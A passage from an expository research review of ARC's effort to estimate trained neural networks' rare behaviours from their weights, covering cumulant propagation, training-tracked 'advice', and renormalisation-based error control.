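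*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a method that estimates activations without sampling. Keeping every third-order cumulant would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole compute budget, so Pepper kept a compressed version and trained a set of corrections on 499,000 random networks. The final error was still 3.9 times that of evenly spread sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. A closely related version would have beaten that sampling method by a factor of 4.7 if it had been given the true means and covariances at every layer. The low-order description is therefore good enough at this depth given accurate values, but nobody has found a way to calculate them with little computation.

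These results concern random networks, the easiest case for the method. They show that a small error at each step does not guarantee a small error at the end, which also matters for ARC's plan to follow a network through training.

### What training changes

In a wide random network, most high-order cumulants are small because the weights are independent. ARC expects specific higher-order terms to become much more important after training. Suppose three neurons take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and training has made the third always equal to the product of the first two. Each has mean zero and every pair is uncorrelated, so their means and covariances are the same as those of three independent neurons. If a neuron in the next layer cubes the sum of the three values, its true average is 6. The Gaussian estimate is 0, and including the third-order cumulant corrects it to 6.

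Keeping every third-order term for a layer of 1,000 neurons would mean tracking about 166 million triples. Training could just as well produce a relation among ten neurons, and the layer contains more than $10^{23}$ groups of ten.

Features that are rarely active cause a different problem. If a neuron's value is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, its third cumulant is about 100 and its fourth about 10,000, measured in units of its standard deviation. Because the cumulants grow with order, no low-order truncation describes this neuron well. A feature that triggers a rare dangerous output could easily be active this rarely.

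Real inputs are a further obstacle, because the theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that people send to a chatbot. ARC suggests using samples to learn the input distribution while still analysing the network from its weights, but it has spent very little time on this so far.

### Advice that follows training

ARC's proposed remedy is to give the estimator "advice" about which of the many higher-order terms to track. In the example with three neurons, the advice would be to track the term involving those three. A second algorithm would update the advice after every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and one training step as the inductive step.

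The matching sampling principle makes this more precise. Let $\pi$ be the advice, which may be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights $\theta$. Let $G$ be the estimator, and split the network's input into a part $c$ that poses a question and a random part $x$. In the time sampling needs for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, $G$ should achieve

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x f(c,x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x f(c,x;\theta)\big].$$

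The right-hand side is the sampling error. The question $c$ prevents the advice from simply being the answer. There are too many possible questions for the advice to list all the answers, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

This version requires only that good advice exist. The "train and explain" version in ARC's 2025 post also requires that an algorithm can find it. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces advice that works on average over training runs. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

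Estimating a trained network's behaviour may require watching it train. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what running it would reveal. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, trying to understand the network from its finished weights alone would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to get around this by recording each piece of structure as training creates it.

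Progress on trained networks is limited. ARC's first serious attempt used a network with one very wide hidden layer and trained only the output weights. The advice described the network as a polynomial in its inputs. ARC believed it could learn this description alongside training, but had only partly solved how to sum the resulting series. Even a full solution would not test the method on the sudden formation of features, because the hidden features in this network never change. In 2026 ARC acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

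In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second, given less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers.

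### From abrupt training to hopeless estimation?

A series expansion may still describe a trained network even if no finite number of terms predicts a sudden change during its training. An expansion of training in $1/n$ or $\eta$ is meant to calculate the final weights, while cumulant propagation takes these weights as given and expands the distribution of the network's activity over inputs.

Estimating a trained network's behaviour from its weights does not require predicting when training would reach them. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when their modular addition network would generalise, but they could read the trigonometric algorithm from its finished weights. The timing of a random escape over a barrier may also be unpredictable, but anyone with the weights knows which solution the network has reached.

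A change that looks abrupt on a loss curve can still be gradual from one training step to the next. If a feature grows along the logistic curve and each step covers 0.01 units of time, its rise from 10% to 90% takes about 440 steps, and no step changes it by more than 0.25 percentage points. Advice that needs only a small revision at each step could track this growth. Catapults are an exception. In the earlier example with width 10,000, a single step cut $\eta\lambda$ from 1.90 to 0.39, so an update that relies on small changes would probably fail there.

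The pessimistic argument is stronger when applied to the advice. A term that will soon matter starts out looking like millions of others. Suppose the important triple has a cumulant that starts at 0.001 and grows logistically, while the cumulants of the other 166 million triples fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of those fluctuations is close to 0.06. The important triple passes that level only at time 4.2, and it is halfway to its final size by 6.9. At the same step size, even a search of every triple throughout training leaves about 275 steps to notice and include it. A relation among ten neurons would be far harder to find by search. Using the gradient might reveal the growing term sooner, but ARC has not shown how to do this in a network that learns features.

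A second difficulty is that nobody knows the estimate's error in advance. Wu and colleagues' bound depends on the weights being random, and no comparable bound covers the terms that advice leaves out after training. One can check the estimate against samples for common behaviour, but not for a mistake that happens once in a billion inputs, which is where ARC most wants to rely on the estimate.

Errors in the advice could also build up. Henry's chain had only 32 layers, but training can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The comparison is imperfect because the estimator can inspect the true weights after each step, while Henry's chain had only its own previous estimate. Still, if an explanation omits a relation when that relation forms, the estimator may not be able to recover it later, especially if it is hidden in the finished weights.

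Abrupt changes during training don't rule out estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, but they make one part of the task harder by leaving less time to find the terms that matter. The other problems would remain if training were gradual, since a relation among ten neurons is just as difficult to list when it forms slowly.

### Other forms of error control

The error of mean-field theory is known only in the limit of large width. At practical widths, researchers usually check the theory by experiment, as Dmitry and Lauren did with single neurons. Such a test can show that a description is wrong, and it measures the error for the quantities and networks tested, but it does not bound the error for a rare output that nobody measured.

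The scale-aware interpretability programme aims to bound the error from discarding detail. It borrows renormalisation from physics, a method that repeatedly replaces a fine description of a system with a coarser one and tracks which details still matter. For example, if one replaces each group of 100 independent random variables with its sum and rescales to keep the variance fixed, the third cumulant shrinks by a factor of 10 and the fourth by a factor of 100. After a few rounds, only the mean and variance matter, and the rate of shrinkage limits the error from ignoring everything else.

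The parts of a trained network are not independent, so the effects of some fine details may grow as the description becomes coarser. The programme needs a way to identify those details and to prove that the effects of the rest shrink. If it succeeded, it would bound the effect of the omitted details, which is the kind of guarantee that ARC's advice lacks. This remains a goal for realistic trained networks.

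Simon and colleagues argue for a less ambitious standard: a theory of deep learning that predicts aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the typical size of a change in the features, and whose predictions experiments can refute. Their model is the ideal gas law, for which physicists know roughly where it fails and by how much. This kind of error control requires stating the range of conditions where the theory applies and recording measurements within that range. That is enough to choose a learning rate or forecast an average loss, but not to show that a particular network makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a billion inputs, because a law for averages can be accurate to several decimal places and still fail to predict any of those mistakes.
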